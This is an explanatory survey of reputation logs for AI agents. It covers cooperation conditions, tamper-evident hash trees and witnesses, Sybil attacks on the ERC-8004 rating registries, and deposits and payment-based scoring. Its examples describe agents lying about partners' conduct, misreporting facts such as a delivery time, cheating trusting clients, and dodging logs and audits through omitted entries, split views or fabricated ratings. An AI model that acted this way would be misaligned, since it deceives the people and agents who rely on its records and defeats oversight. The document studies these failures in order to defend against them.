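Both l/(1 + l) and the requirement on g come from the incentives of particular agents. Suppose a share μ of agents have fewer than K recorded defections, and an agent with K − 1 meets a partner with K or more. GrimK requires the agent to defect, which raises its own count to K. If it cooperated instead, it would lose l but keep its good record until it next met a partner with K or more. Before then, it could expect μ/(1 − μ) more rounds of mutual cooperation, each worth 1. It is willing to punish only if l is greater than μ/(1 − μ), so μ must be below l/(1 + l).

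A newcomer with a clean record may instead be tempted to cheat a cooperator. Its record worsens whenever it meets a partner over the limit, so one extra defection brings it to K about 1/(1 − μ) rounds sooner, and it loses μ for each of those rounds. It suffers this loss only if it survives long enough to reach K, which has probability 1 − μ. The expected loss from cheating is therefore μ, which deters the newcomer only if μ is greater than g.

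The choice of K determines whether μ falls between these two bounds. If K is too low, errors and meetings with offenders soon push most long-lived agents over the limit, μ drops below g, and agents gain by cheating. If K is too high, μ rises above l/(1 + l), and agents near the limit prefer cooperating with offenders to becoming offenders themselves. A very high K also lets an agent with a clean record defect many times before it faces any consequences.

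Clark and colleagues show how sensitive μ is to K with an example where δ = 0.8 and the error rate is 2%. If everyone follows the rule with K = 1, the share of agents in good standing settles at 25%. With K = 2, it settles at 99% if everyone starts with a clean record, but at 65% if everyone starts above the limit.

The donation game never meets GrimK's condition. There g equals l, and l is always greater than l/(1 + l).

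The record-keeping paper finds that more elaborate strategies reach nearly full cooperation in more cases, provided that g < l and either g < 1 or l > g + g². When g < 1, agents divide the rounds into interleaved games, and within each game two agents cooperate if both have spotless records. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, this rule works only if δ is between 0.33 and 0.71. Agents with δ = 0.99 would be too patient to punish, but if they looked only at every 34th past round, their effective δ would be 0.99³⁴ ≈ 0.71, just below the upper limit.

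For g ≥ 1, some agents have to act as "supercooperators". When they are close to the limit, these agents cooperate even with known defectors to avoid crossing it. This rewards defectors, but it leaves fewer agents with bad records, so the others punish less often and keep their own good records longer.

Agents can avoid much of this complexity if they can walk away before an exchange takes place. Clark and colleagues add an exit option to the prisoner's dilemma. If either player exits, both get the same payoff, which is lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation. Nobody is tempted to exit when the partner is about to cooperate, so readers can ignore exits and penalise only defections. An agent that meets an offender can then exit and keep a clean record. This does not help with one-way favours like the hospital's, because walking away saves c just as refusing does.

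### Adding what the partner did

The record-keeping paper's main result is that if each entry also records how the immediate partner behaved, a strict equilibrium can sustain nearly full cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game, when agents live long and errors are rare.

In the simplest version, agents in good standing cooperate with each other and defect on everyone else, and agents in bad standing always defect. An agent stays in good standing as long as every interaction on its record ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Readers don't need the partner's history, because the partner's action shows its standing. A partner in good standing would have cooperated, so mutual defection looks like punishment and one-sided defection looks like cheating. The penalty W now applies to defecting on a cooperator but not to defecting on a defector, and W no longer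 has to be less than l.

In Clark and colleagues' construction, an agent that cooperates with a defector also loses its standing. This seems unnecessary for the prisoner's dilemma, since the cooperator already loses l. A log for AI agents could penalise only the defector.

Clark and colleagues classify ratings on eBay and Amazon Marketplace as first-order, because users see nothing about how a trader's earlier partners behaved. Airbnb users, however, can also look up the feedback a prospective partner left for others, which gives them some context.

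More context does not always help readers who see only a sample of past interactions. Heller and Mohlin found that showing both players' actions in each sampled interaction sustains cooperation only if g < (l + 1)/2, which in the donation game means b > 2c. If g is larger, future partners would have to punish a defection more than half the time to deter it. A player seen defecting against a cooperator would then more likely be a normal player punishing an earlier defection than a player who always defects. A player seen defecting against a defector would look more dangerous, even if the defection was justified.

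Cooperation becomes possible in every prisoner's dilemma if observers see only how a player treated partners who cooperated. Future partners then never see the player's justified refusals to cooperate with defectors.

The table applies these conditions to three games. The small favour has b = 1.1 and c = 1, so g = l = 10.

| What others can see | Condition | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | Small favour | Shared dataset, g = 0.5, l = 2.5 |
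|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of defections (GrimK) | g < l/(1 + l) | no | no | yes |
| All own actions, strict equilibrium | g < l, and g < 1 or l > g + g² | no | no | yes |
| All own actions, indifferent agents | δ ≥ g/(1 + g) and δ ≥ l/(1 + l) | if δ ≥ 0.33 | if δ ≥ 0.91 | if δ ≥ 0.71 |
| Sample of both sides' actions | g < (l + 1)/2 | yes | no | yes |
| Sample of actions toward cooperators | none | yes | yes | yes |
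| All interactions, both sides' actions | none | yes | yes | yes |

The last three rows assume that both agents act at the same time, or at least before either has fully seen what the other does. Clark and colleagues concede that recording the partner's action is not enough if one agent can move first. A known offender could cooperate first, and a partner that then defected would appear to have cheated a cooperator. So the partner would cooperate, and the offender would escape punishment.

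A one-way favour has a similar problem, because the clinic only asks for the delivery times and takes no action that would show its standing. In both cases, the entry has to point readers to the partner's own record.

### Four entries, two readings

Suppose four agents exchange one-way favours, and the log contains these entries in order. The laboratory has never refused anyone. The middle columns compare an actions-only reading with a simple standing norm, and the last column applies the same norm with the first entry missing.

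| Entry | Actions only | With context | With context, entry 1 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The broker refuses the laboratory | counts against the broker | counts against the broker | – |
| 2. The clinic refuses the broker | counts against the clinic | justified | counts against the clinic |
| 3. The pharmacy refuses the clinic | counts against the pharmacy | counts against the pharmacy | justified |
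| 4. The clinic refuses the pharmacy | counts against the clinic | justified | counts against the clinic |

If the record lists only actions, the clinic has two refusals and looks worse than the broker, whose refusal started the dispute. Adding context shows that the clinic is the only one of the three refusing agents whose refusals were all justified. It refused the broker for refusing an innocent laboratory, and the pharmacy for refusing the clinic without good reason. The pharmacy may have acted in good faith if it saw only the clinic's list of actions.

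To judge the pharmacy's refusal, a reader has to follow the links back to entry 1. A reader who checked only whether the clinic had ever refused anyone would excuse the pharmacy, because the clinic had refused the broker. If these had been two-way exchanges, entry 3 would show that the clinic supplied its half and the pharmacy withheld its own, and the reader could stop there.

The last column shows how fragile contextual verdicts are. Without entry 1, the broker's record is clean and all three later verdicts reverse.

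### Fields for an entry

These results suggest a minimum list of fields for a log of dealings between AI agents.

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Both parties' identifiers | Readers cannot tell whether a refusal was justified unless they know whom the agent refused. |
| The request, with its approximate cost and benefit | These values determine g and l, and they let readers discount a long list of trivial favours. |
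| What each party did | In a two-way exchange, the partner's action is all the context readers need. |
| When each party acted | An offender that cooperates first can otherwise make a justified refusal look like cheating. Dates also allow old entries to expire. |
| Whether the agent declined the deal, or accepted and did not deliver | Readers can ignore exits from two-way exchanges and penalise only broken agreements. |
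| A hash of the partner's record as the agent saw it | Readers should judge a refusal by what the agent could know then, not by what the partner did later. |
| A link to the entry that justifies a refusal | Readers can check the stated reason directly and follow the chain back. |

The entry should not include a verdict, because the leading eight norms differ on three of the eight possible situations, and readers who have the facts can apply whichever norm they use.

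Adding context also gives agents a new reason to lie. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent asked to report only its partner's behaviour gains nothing by lying, because its report does not affect its own record. Once the partner's behaviour can excuse a refusal, an agent that cheated can clear itself by claiming that its partner cheated too. Each party should therefore sign for its own action, and a reader should give little weight to one party's unsupported account of the other's action.

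## Making the log verifiable, and what the proof leaves out

In the last example, the clinic keeps its good standing only because entry 1 shows that the broker refused the laboratory first. The broker would therefore like entry 1 deleted, and the log's operator, whoever runs the computers that store it, could do this as a favour or for a fee. The standard way to make such a deletion detectable is to add signatures, a hash chain, a hash tree and a signed summary to a plain list of entries.

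### Signed entries in a chain

The operator cannot forge an agent's signature, and changing a single character of a signed entry makes the signature invalid. But the operator can still delete or reorder entries.

Anyone who steals the broker's key can sign as the broker until the owner revokes the key, and can put any date on an entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that readers use the time an entry was added to the log, rather than the signer's date, to decide whether it came before or after a revocation.

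A *hash chain* makes deletion visible. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same output. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If the operator deletes entry 1, entry 2 still contains entry 1's hash. The operator can replace that hash, but this changes the hash of entry 2, so it also has to update entry 3, and so on to the end. The last hash then differs from the one readers saw before.

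A reader who has only the latest hash in a chain must go through every later entry to confirm an old one. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that proving one entry in a chain of 80 million might take 800 MB. Their prototype needed 3 KB because it arranged the hashes in a tree.

### An eight-entry tree, worked by hand

Suppose the log holds the four entries from the example and four later ones. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. H stands for the hash function.

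| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, h₇, h₈ |
| Pairs | A = H(h₁, h₂), B = H(h₃, h₄), C = H(h₅, h₆), D = H(h₇, h₈) |
| Fours | E = H(A, B), F = H(C, D) |
| Root | H(E, F) |

This is a *Merkle tree*, and its root depends on every entry. At regular intervals the operator signs a *checkpoint*, a line of text containing the root, the number of entries and the time. *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, describes logs of this kind for AI agents. Its system issues a checkpoint every five minutes.

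Now the clinic wants to convince the pharmacy that entry 1 is in the log. It sends the entry and three hashes: h₂, B and F. The pharmacy already has the checkpoint. It hashes the entry to get h₁ and computes

A = H(h₁, h₂), then E = H(A, B), then the root H(E, F).

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, entry 1 is in the log, and the pharmacy did not have to see any of the other seven entries. The three hashes, h₂, B and F, are an *inclusion proof*. If the clinic had changed a word of entry 1, it would need false values for these hashes that still led to the same root, and it would have to break the hash function to find them.

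Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log behind one particular checkpoint. The operator could still rewrite history between two checkpoints. To rule this out, a reader asks for a *consistency proof*, which shows that the newer log contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the pharmacy has a checkpoint from when the log held six entries, with root H(E, C), and another for eight entries. The operator sends E, C and D, and the pharmacy checks that

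H(E, C) equals the old root and H(E, H(C, D)) equals the new one.

If the operator had altered entry 1 in the meantime, E would have changed, and no single value of E would produce both roots.

Both proofs are short enough to work out on paper, but programs can still get them wrong. The IETF draft's own verifier accepted forged proofs for logs of more than 2³² entries, because it halved the tree size with an operation that handles only 32 bits.

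The proofs are also useless if nobody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one honest auditor examines each checkpoint. They require any participant who adds an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint to the auditors immediately, so that the participant cannot later help the operator roll the log back.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass all these checks by keeping two logs. It shows the clinic a log that contains the broker's refusal and shows the pharmacy one that does not. Each log has valid signatures and grows consistently. The pharmacy cannot detect this *split view* alone, but if it compares checkpoints with the clinic, they will find different roots for the same log at the same size, and the operator's signatures on both prove the fraud.

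Strangers rarely get to compare checkpoints, so the IETF draft assigns the job to *witnesses*, independent parties that follow the log. A witness that belongs to the operator adds no protection. Each witness regularly fetches the latest checkpoint, verifies the operator's signature and asks for a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it saw. If everything matches, it adds its own signature to the checkpoint and publishes it somewhere the operator cannot write. If the operator shows different logs to different witnesses, anyone can find the contradiction by comparing what they published.

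Reviews of the draft's software found two ways to fake this assurance. First, a witness that sees a log for the first time has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with, so its signature shows only that the operator signed something. An operator could rewrite a log, give it a new name and collect a fresh signature, so the draft tells readers not to count first-time signatures. Second, the software sometimes verified a history with a key supplied in the same file, so a forger could have invented a history, signed it with a new key and sent both together. To prevent this, readers need to get at least one key through a separate channel.

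Witnessed checkpoints also make it hard to fake a long track record. An agent can fabricate five years of good conduct in one afternoon, but the checkpoints will show that the log received all the entries that afternoon.

### Entries the operator leaves out

An operator can omit an entry without deleting anything by never adding it to the log. The IETF draft therefore recommends that the operator return a signed receipt as soon as it accepts an entry. If the clinic holds a receipt for an entry that no later checkpoint covers, it can publish the receipt as evidence that the operator dropped the entry. But the receipt cannot force the operator to add the entry, and an operator that intends to drop it can decline to issue one. The clinic's best response is to submit the entry to several independent logs.

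An operator can also omit entries when someone reads the log. Figuera points out that an operator asked for an agent's twenty entries can return only ten, each with a valid inclusion proof. One remedy is for the operator to sign a statement that its answer is complete. A reader can also download the whole log and search it, or query several logs that hold the same entries.

The IETF draft makes such gaps easier to spot by giving each agent its own log. A reader who receives entries 1, 2 and 4 can tell that entry 3 is missing because entry 4 does not link to entry 2. If the operator omits the most recent entries, the entry count no longer matches the checkpoint.

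Omissions do more harm when they are deliberate. By the earlier calculation, a log that captured one interaction in 198 at random could still deter patient agents from defecting, so an operator that loses a few entries in a crash does little harm. But if the operator omits the broker's refusals on request, the log no longer deters the broker, however complete the other entries are.

### Earlier systems and the proposals for agents

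Most of this technology predates AI agents. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), each computer in a network logged the signed messages it sent and received. Any other computer could fetch that log and replay it through a correct copy of the program, and a different result was evidence of a fault. Crosby and Wallach published their tree two years later. Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, applied such trees to the certificates that tell browsers which key belongs to which website. Zhang puts the number of certificates it protects in the billions. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), a message to a cryptography mailing list, identifies Certificate Transparency's trees as the ones Crosby and Wallach describe.

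PeerReview's replay test does not carry over well to AI agents because it requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models usually do not. A log can prove which answer an agent gave, but replaying the conversation cannot show that the agent should have given a different one.

The proposals for agents are recent, and few people use them.

| Proposal | Main idea | Standing |
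|---|---|---|
| *The Agent Record* | A separate log for each agent, checked by outside witnesses | Individual draft of August 2026, which expires on 13 February 2027. One registry with more than 600 agents runs it. |
| PunkGo (Zhang) | A program on the owner's computer that records what agents submit to it | Prototype of February 2026 |
| Sello (Figuera) | The service that an agent calls signs a receipt | Working code, but no service had adopted it by mid-2026 |
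| K-Veritas (Keita and Homan) | A recorder that must log an action before it takes effect | Position paper with a tool in public use |

The IETF draft has no official endorsement, and as of the August version, nobody outside the project had rebuilt its verifier from the text.

PunkGo shows that logging need not slow agents down much. The median processing time was 0.67 milliseconds for a read and about 1.27 milliseconds for a create, change or execute action. The prototype handled about 400 actions per second, enough for one person's agents. Generating an inclusion proof took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 because the program loads every stored hash for each proof.

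Zhang wants PunkGo to protect owners from their own agents. It does not protect strangers from the owner, because anyone with administrator rights on the computer can stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. A record meant for strangers would need outside witnesses, which PunkGo does not yet have.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, mainly want researchers to prove that their reported results came from real computations, but they extend the idea to AI agents. In computer security, *non-repudiation* means that a party cannot later deny what it did. Under their definition of *agent non-repudiation*, the designers first specify which actions an agent must account for, such as messages, tool calls and file changes. For each such action, the log must then contain an entry that ties together

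- the identity of the agent that acted,
- the inputs and outputs at that moment, and
- the position of the action in the session.

No one, including the agent's operator, must be able to deny or change a log entry without a verifier detecting it. Keita and Homan add a separate requirement, *completeness by construction*, which means that the system must make it impossible for a specified action to take effect before it is logged. Telling an agent to log its own actions is not enough, because a faulty agent can act without logging. K-Veritas meets the requirement by placing a recorder between the agent and its tools. Keita and Homan concede that such software cannot protect itself from someone who has modified the underlying operating system.

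### What an unaltered entry does not establish

Suppose the hospital's agent tells the clinic that the supplier delivers in 9 days, although its own figures give 30. Both agents sign the entry, it goes into the log, and every proof succeeds. The proofs establish that the hospital's agent sent the number 9, but not whether that number is correct. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can insert garbage. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log is in order, and only other stations nearby or a satellite image can expose the error.

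The log still helps the clinic, because when the goods arrive after 30 days, the hospital cannot claim to have said 30 all along. The clinic can then add an entry disputing the first one, which stays unchanged. An unaltered log preserves statements, whether true or false, so that they can be checked against later evidence.

The proofs also do not show that the agent logged everything it did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent normally writes its own log and nothing else records each action. To show that nothing is missing, an auditor needs a record that the audited party does not write, such as the log of a gateway that every relevant action must pass through.

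This gap is a particular problem for reciprocity, where refusals are what most need recording. When the hospital's agent ignores the clinic, it calls no tool, changes no file and sends no message, so a log of actions stays empty. One solution is for the clinic to post its request to the log first, so that the lack of an answer is visible. Similarly, Haeberlen and colleagues treat a computer that does not respond as *suspected*, since its message may only be late, and others can stop dealing with it until it answers. A reader of an agent log could likewise treat an overdue request as a possible refusal.

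A verifiable log does not prove what an agent intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats proving that a key holder signed something as routine, but proving that a person understood and intended the particular result as an open problem. Records of cooperation have the same limitation. A refusal caused by a crashed database looks the same in the log as a selfish one, and an agent may have helped only because someone misconfigured it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals a record of each agent run, covers the calls and file changes it observes but not the model's reasoning.

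An agent can also follow the rules and still defeat their purpose. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage network where users declare how much space they will contribute. A user who declares zero breaks no rule if zero is allowed. The only remedy is a better rule, such as a minimum contribution.

### Comparing four sources of entries

How much readers can trust a log entry depends on who produced it. The table compares four kinds of evidence by which false claims each can expose.

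| Source | False claims it can expose | False claims it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | A later account that contradicts the report | Invented actions and omitted ones |
| The counterparty's signature | A wrong account of what the agent sent or requested | Deals that both sides invented, and deals that the counterparty never signed |
| A payment record | A claim that the buyer never paid, or a paid sale with no payment behind it | Late, poor or missing delivery |
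| Trusted hardware | Hidden or altered actions that needed the hardware's signature | Actions that bypass the hardware, and false content |

An agent's own report is weak evidence in its favour. *NovaFabric* acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can produce a valid record of events that never happened. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, keeps the key in a separate program called the kernel, so the agent's own code cannot forge an entry, though a dishonest operator who controls the kernel still can. Self-reports are more convincing when they hurt the signer. For example, there is little reason to doubt a signed entry in which the hospital's agent admits that it refused the clinic.

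A counterparty's signature is harder to fake because the agent does not hold the key. In Figuera's Sello, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time. The method fails if the service colludes with the agent's operator, although an invented action that should have involved several services will lack receipts from the honest ones. It also does not cover services that see no reason to issue receipts, which by Figuera's account was all of them. Only the owner can decrypt the receipts, so strangers see only what the owner shows them. In a one-way favour, the recipient may also take the help and never sign a receipt.

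Payment records have the advantage that someone has usually parted with money. They can show whether a buyer paid and when, but not whether the seller delivered. Someone who owns two accounts can also create a false history by making payments between them. Unpaid help, such as the hospital's favour to the clinic, leaves no payment record.

Trusted hardware signs records with a key that its user cannot extract. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes routing every agent call that needs a credential through such a device. The device records every call it signs or refuses, whereas PunkGo does not record the actions it rejects. Every signed call includes the latest hash of the device's log, so the services that the agent contacts all become witnesses. The computer's administrator can switch the device off, but a regular signed heartbeat makes the interruption visible. Actions that need no credential,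 such as editing a local file, are reported by the agent software itself and labeled as self-reported in the log. Crosby and Wallach object that such hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access, which an agent's owner often has.

If the clinic signed its request and the hospital signed its answer, those signatures would settle most disputes between them. The two could tell whether the delivery time was correct only after the clinic, or another customer of the same supplier, logged the date the goods arrived.

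## Tying records to identities and resisting fabricated entries

Signatures and hash trees tie an entry to a key, but they do not tie the key to its owner, who can create a new one in a fraction of a second for free. The conditions under which agents gain nothing by cheating all assume that an agent with a bad record has to keep it.

### Leaving a name, selling it, or changing what is behind it

If newcomers receive the same help as agents with long, clean records, an agent can refuse to help, save the cost c, and come back in the next round under a new name. No agent loses anything by doing this, however large δ is.

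The economists Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in 2001 in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Their solution is to make newcomers pay dues, which means that they help established agents and get no help in return. When agents pair off in each round to exchange favours, one round of dues is enough if most partners are established. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name saves c now, but in the next round it earns −c instead of b − c, so it loses b. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

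c ≤ δb,

which is the familiar threshold δ ≥ c/b.

The dues also reduce what honest newcomers earn. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that expects ten rounds earns 17 instead of 20, and one that expects two rounds earns 1 instead of 4. Friedman and Resnick proved that when agents can take new names for free, no other arrangement sustains substantially more cooperation. A community with free names therefore has to distrust strangers, and agents with short lives lose the largest share of their earnings.

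An owner can also sell a good reputation. In ERC-8004, each agent's identity is a transferable token and ratings stay attached to the agent's number, so whoever buys the token takes over the record. The blockchain shows the transfer, but many transfers are innocent. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. An owner who hands over the private key instead leaves no trace. Honest buyers will pay only up to what the record can earn, so dishonest buyers will tend to outbid them whenever one betrayal would bring in more.

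Finally, the owner can keep the name and replace the model behind it. The record still deters cheating because the owner has something to lose, but old entries become a poor guide to what the agent will do next. The registration file in Ethereum's ERC-8004 has fields for a name, a description and endpoints, but none for the model. If each log entry names the model that acted, as *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* proposes, readers can at least discount entries from before the change.

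### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

An agent with a long record has more to lose, but Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show that whether this makes it safer depends on how patient it is. In their model, an agent's reputation consists of a score and a measure of how much evidence supports it, and both attract business. In each period the agent either serves its clients and earns a fee f per unit of business, or steals a share θ of what they have entrusted to it and restarts with a poor record. A better reputation therefore increases both the fees the agent can earn and the amount it can steal.

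If reputation changes slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

θ > f/(1 − β),

where β measures how much the next period's income counts and so resembles δ. The right-hand side is the fee income from one unit of business over the agent's whole future. With f = 0.06 and θ = 0.7, which are illustrative values and not measurements, the balance tips at β ≈ 0.91. At β = 0.95, future fees are worth 1.2 per unit, more than the 0.7 an agent could steal, and a growing reputation makes it more reliable. At β = 0.9 they are worth only 0.6, and temptation rises with the trust an agent has earned. A client that cannot estimate β would do well to cap what it entrusts to any one agent, however good its record.

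Gatta and colleagues also find that cheating is more attractive if the agent can keep part of its reputation afterwards. Average ratings allow this, because an agent with 1,000 ratings of 100 that cheats once and receives a zero still averages 99.9.

### Many names at once

One owner can also run many agents that pretend to be independent. The computer scientist John Douceur named this the *Sybil attack* in 2002, and the false agents are called *Sybil identities*. He argued that the attack is always possible under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches that identities belong to different parties. A system could make every identity perform a computation that occupies a whole machine, but this works only if all participants have similar resources and have to perform it at the same time.

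Sybil identities can collect help without returning it. An owner could send the hospital 1,000 new agents, each with a clean record and asking for one favour. Under a standing norm, the hospital's agent would have to help them all, losing 1,000 units, or accumulate unjustified refusals. Dues prevent this by excusing agents that refuse to help newcomers.

Sybil identities can also praise each other. This achieves nothing under a rule like GrimK, which counts only recorded defections. But when new names are free, the absence of defections proves very little, so readers of the record look for evidence of good conduct, which Sybil identities can fabricate. Separate owners can also collude by rating each other's agents highly, and no check for duplicate owners will catch them.

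In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman asked which reputation functions an agent cannot manipulate by creating false identities, known as Sybil identities. They represented agents as points in a network, linked by their dealings. A *symmetric* function depends only on the pattern of links and treats all agents alike, as a count of positive ratings does. Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful symmetric function resists Sybil identities. An attacker can build a copy of the entire network out of false agents and take the place of the best-rated agent in the copy. Because the copy has the same pattern of links as the original, the function gives the attacker the same score as that agent.

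An *asymmetric* function starts from an agent the reader already trusts, usually the reader itself, and follows the links outward. The copy then earns no trust, because no honest agent links to it. *Maximum flow*, one such function, treats links as pipes of limited width and computes how much can pass from the reader to another agent. Publishing a single score per agent for all readers of a shared log therefore invites manipulation, but readers can safely share the entries and compute their own scores.

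### What happened in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, is a large-scale trial of an open reputation log for agents. It has three registries:

- The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and a token that points to a file describing it.
- The *Reputation Registry* stores clients' ratings. A client can revoke a rating, but the revoked entry stays visible.
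- The *Validation Registry* is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running a job again. Nobody had deployed it on the three blockchains studied by mid-May.

Ethereum's published text limits scores to between 0 and 100 and lets clients rate an agent only if the agent has signed an authorisation. Even so, according to the text, Sybil attacks are still possible. The contracts examined in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* have neither safeguard. Any address except those of the agent's owner and operators can rate the agent, and a score can be almost any number.

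The study collected all registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
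| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A new wallet cannot pay transaction fees until someone sends it some of the blockchain's currency. The study traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. It flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account.

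This method can link unrelated wallets and miss related ones. It would link strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange, if the exchange pays out from an ordinary account. It would also link customers whose wallets were set up by the same platform. A careful attacker could avoid being linked by funding each wallet from a different source. The method also leaves out wallets first funded by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. This excludes the clearest case of coordination in the study, in which a single operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets on Base. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again.

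The study's abstract says that these reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but its description of the method refers only to "candidate" campaigns. The evidence for automation is stronger than the evidence for fraud. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 73% of the records gave a score of 70. Someone trying to promote those agents would presumably have chosen 100. Among agents that also had other feedback, flagged records raised the typical affected score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

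The ratings are nearly useless even if the flags are ignored. Almost none of the records have evidence of a transaction behind them, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that agents there use. The scores also can't be compared, because some reviewers used the same field for revenue in dollars and others used it for a yes or no.

The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, which makes manipulation easier. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one further rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping scores at 100 would stop this attack but not slower ones. To raise the average of an agent with n ratings from a to 90, an attacker would need n(90 − a)/10 further ratings of 100, which is 20 for an agent with ten ratings averaging 70. Most agents have so few ratings that one more would be enough for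 the median agent on each chain.

### What a fabricated record has to cost

At $0.0027 per entry, 1,000 favourable entries on Base cost $2.70. If they persuade one client to hand over $500, the attacker gains $497.30. But among Base agents with payments that the study could attribute to them, the median had received only $0.70 in total and the mean was $16.74. An attacker would lose money buying 1,000 entries to steal $0.70, but if one entry were enough, it would cost about 1/259 of the amount stolen.

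A deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats can close the gap. Let G be what the agent gains from a betrayal, k the price of a new name, L the income it loses while it rebuilds its record, D the deposit, and p the chance that it actually loses the deposit. Cheating does not pay if G ≤ k + L + pD, so the deposit must satisfy

D ≥ (G − k − L)/p.

A valuable record therefore reduces the deposit an agent needs. If G = $500, k is negligible, p = 0.9 and rebuilding the record costs the agent $300 in lost income, a deposit of $222 is enough.

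However, an agent that can buy a fake record doesn't have to rebuild an honest one. If m fake entries at a price of e each are as convincing as the record it lost, then L is at most m · e. With 1,000 entries at Base prices, L is at most $2.70, however many years of honest work the old record contained, and the required deposit rises to $553. Cheap fabrication therefore lets strangers deceive readers and leaves agents with genuine records little to lose.

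Without a deposit, fabricating a record has to cost at least as much as the betrayal it makes possible:

m · e ≥ G − k.

For G = $500 and m = 1,000, each entry would have to cost about $0.50, or 185 times the price on Base. Honest agents would have to pay this too. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a median payment of one cent over x402, the protocol that carries most payments between agents, so a flat $0.50 fee would make most of those purchases pointless.

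G also has to include everything an agent could steal before anyone reports it. An agent with a $500 deposit and ten clients who have each entrusted it with $500 can cheat them all in the same minute, so the model of Gatta and colleagues makes the deposit proportional to the agent's current business. However, deposited money earns less than it could elsewhere. They find that if this loss is large, raising the deposit can make cheating more tempting for the busiest agents, because it reduces their honest income. Even so, a higher deposit never turned honest behaviour into cheating in their model.

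### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

**Payments as evidence.** Ramji and colleagues work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments between agents. Their system, Anduin, ignores ratings and scores sellers only from records of who has paid whom. Suppose the clinic's agent has paid a translation service $4, and another buyer has paid the same service $8 and a courier $8. In the basic version, $4 can flow from the clinic through the service and the other buyer to the courier, so the courier's score for the clinic is 4. An attacker can have its own fake buyers pay its own courier any amount, because it gets the money back. But to connect those buyers to the clinic, it has to pay the translation service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fabricated score cannot exceed the amount the attacker has paid to honest sellers, however many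 identities it uses.

The test covered 813 buyers. Placing a fake seller at the top of every buyer's list would cost at least $8,259 with the best version of the method, compared with $358 if the system only counted shared customers. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which new seller a buyer would try next. The best version ranked the right seller first for 22.8% of buyers, and counting shared customers did so for 23.2%.

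Whether $8,259 is enough to deter an attacker depends on how much the attacker can take. It is 20% of what these buyers spent in 90 days, but only about $10 per buyer, since one payment to a popular seller counts with all of that seller's customers. Reaching the top of the largest buyer's list costs $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending, so the attack is profitable if it diverts more than that. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's seller, so it does not cover a seller with real customers that later exploits its reputation.

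Anduin charges newcomers nothing, but a new seller has no score until someone who shares a supplier with the reader buys from it, and a new buyer sees no scores at first. Anduin would never count the hospital's unpaid favours.

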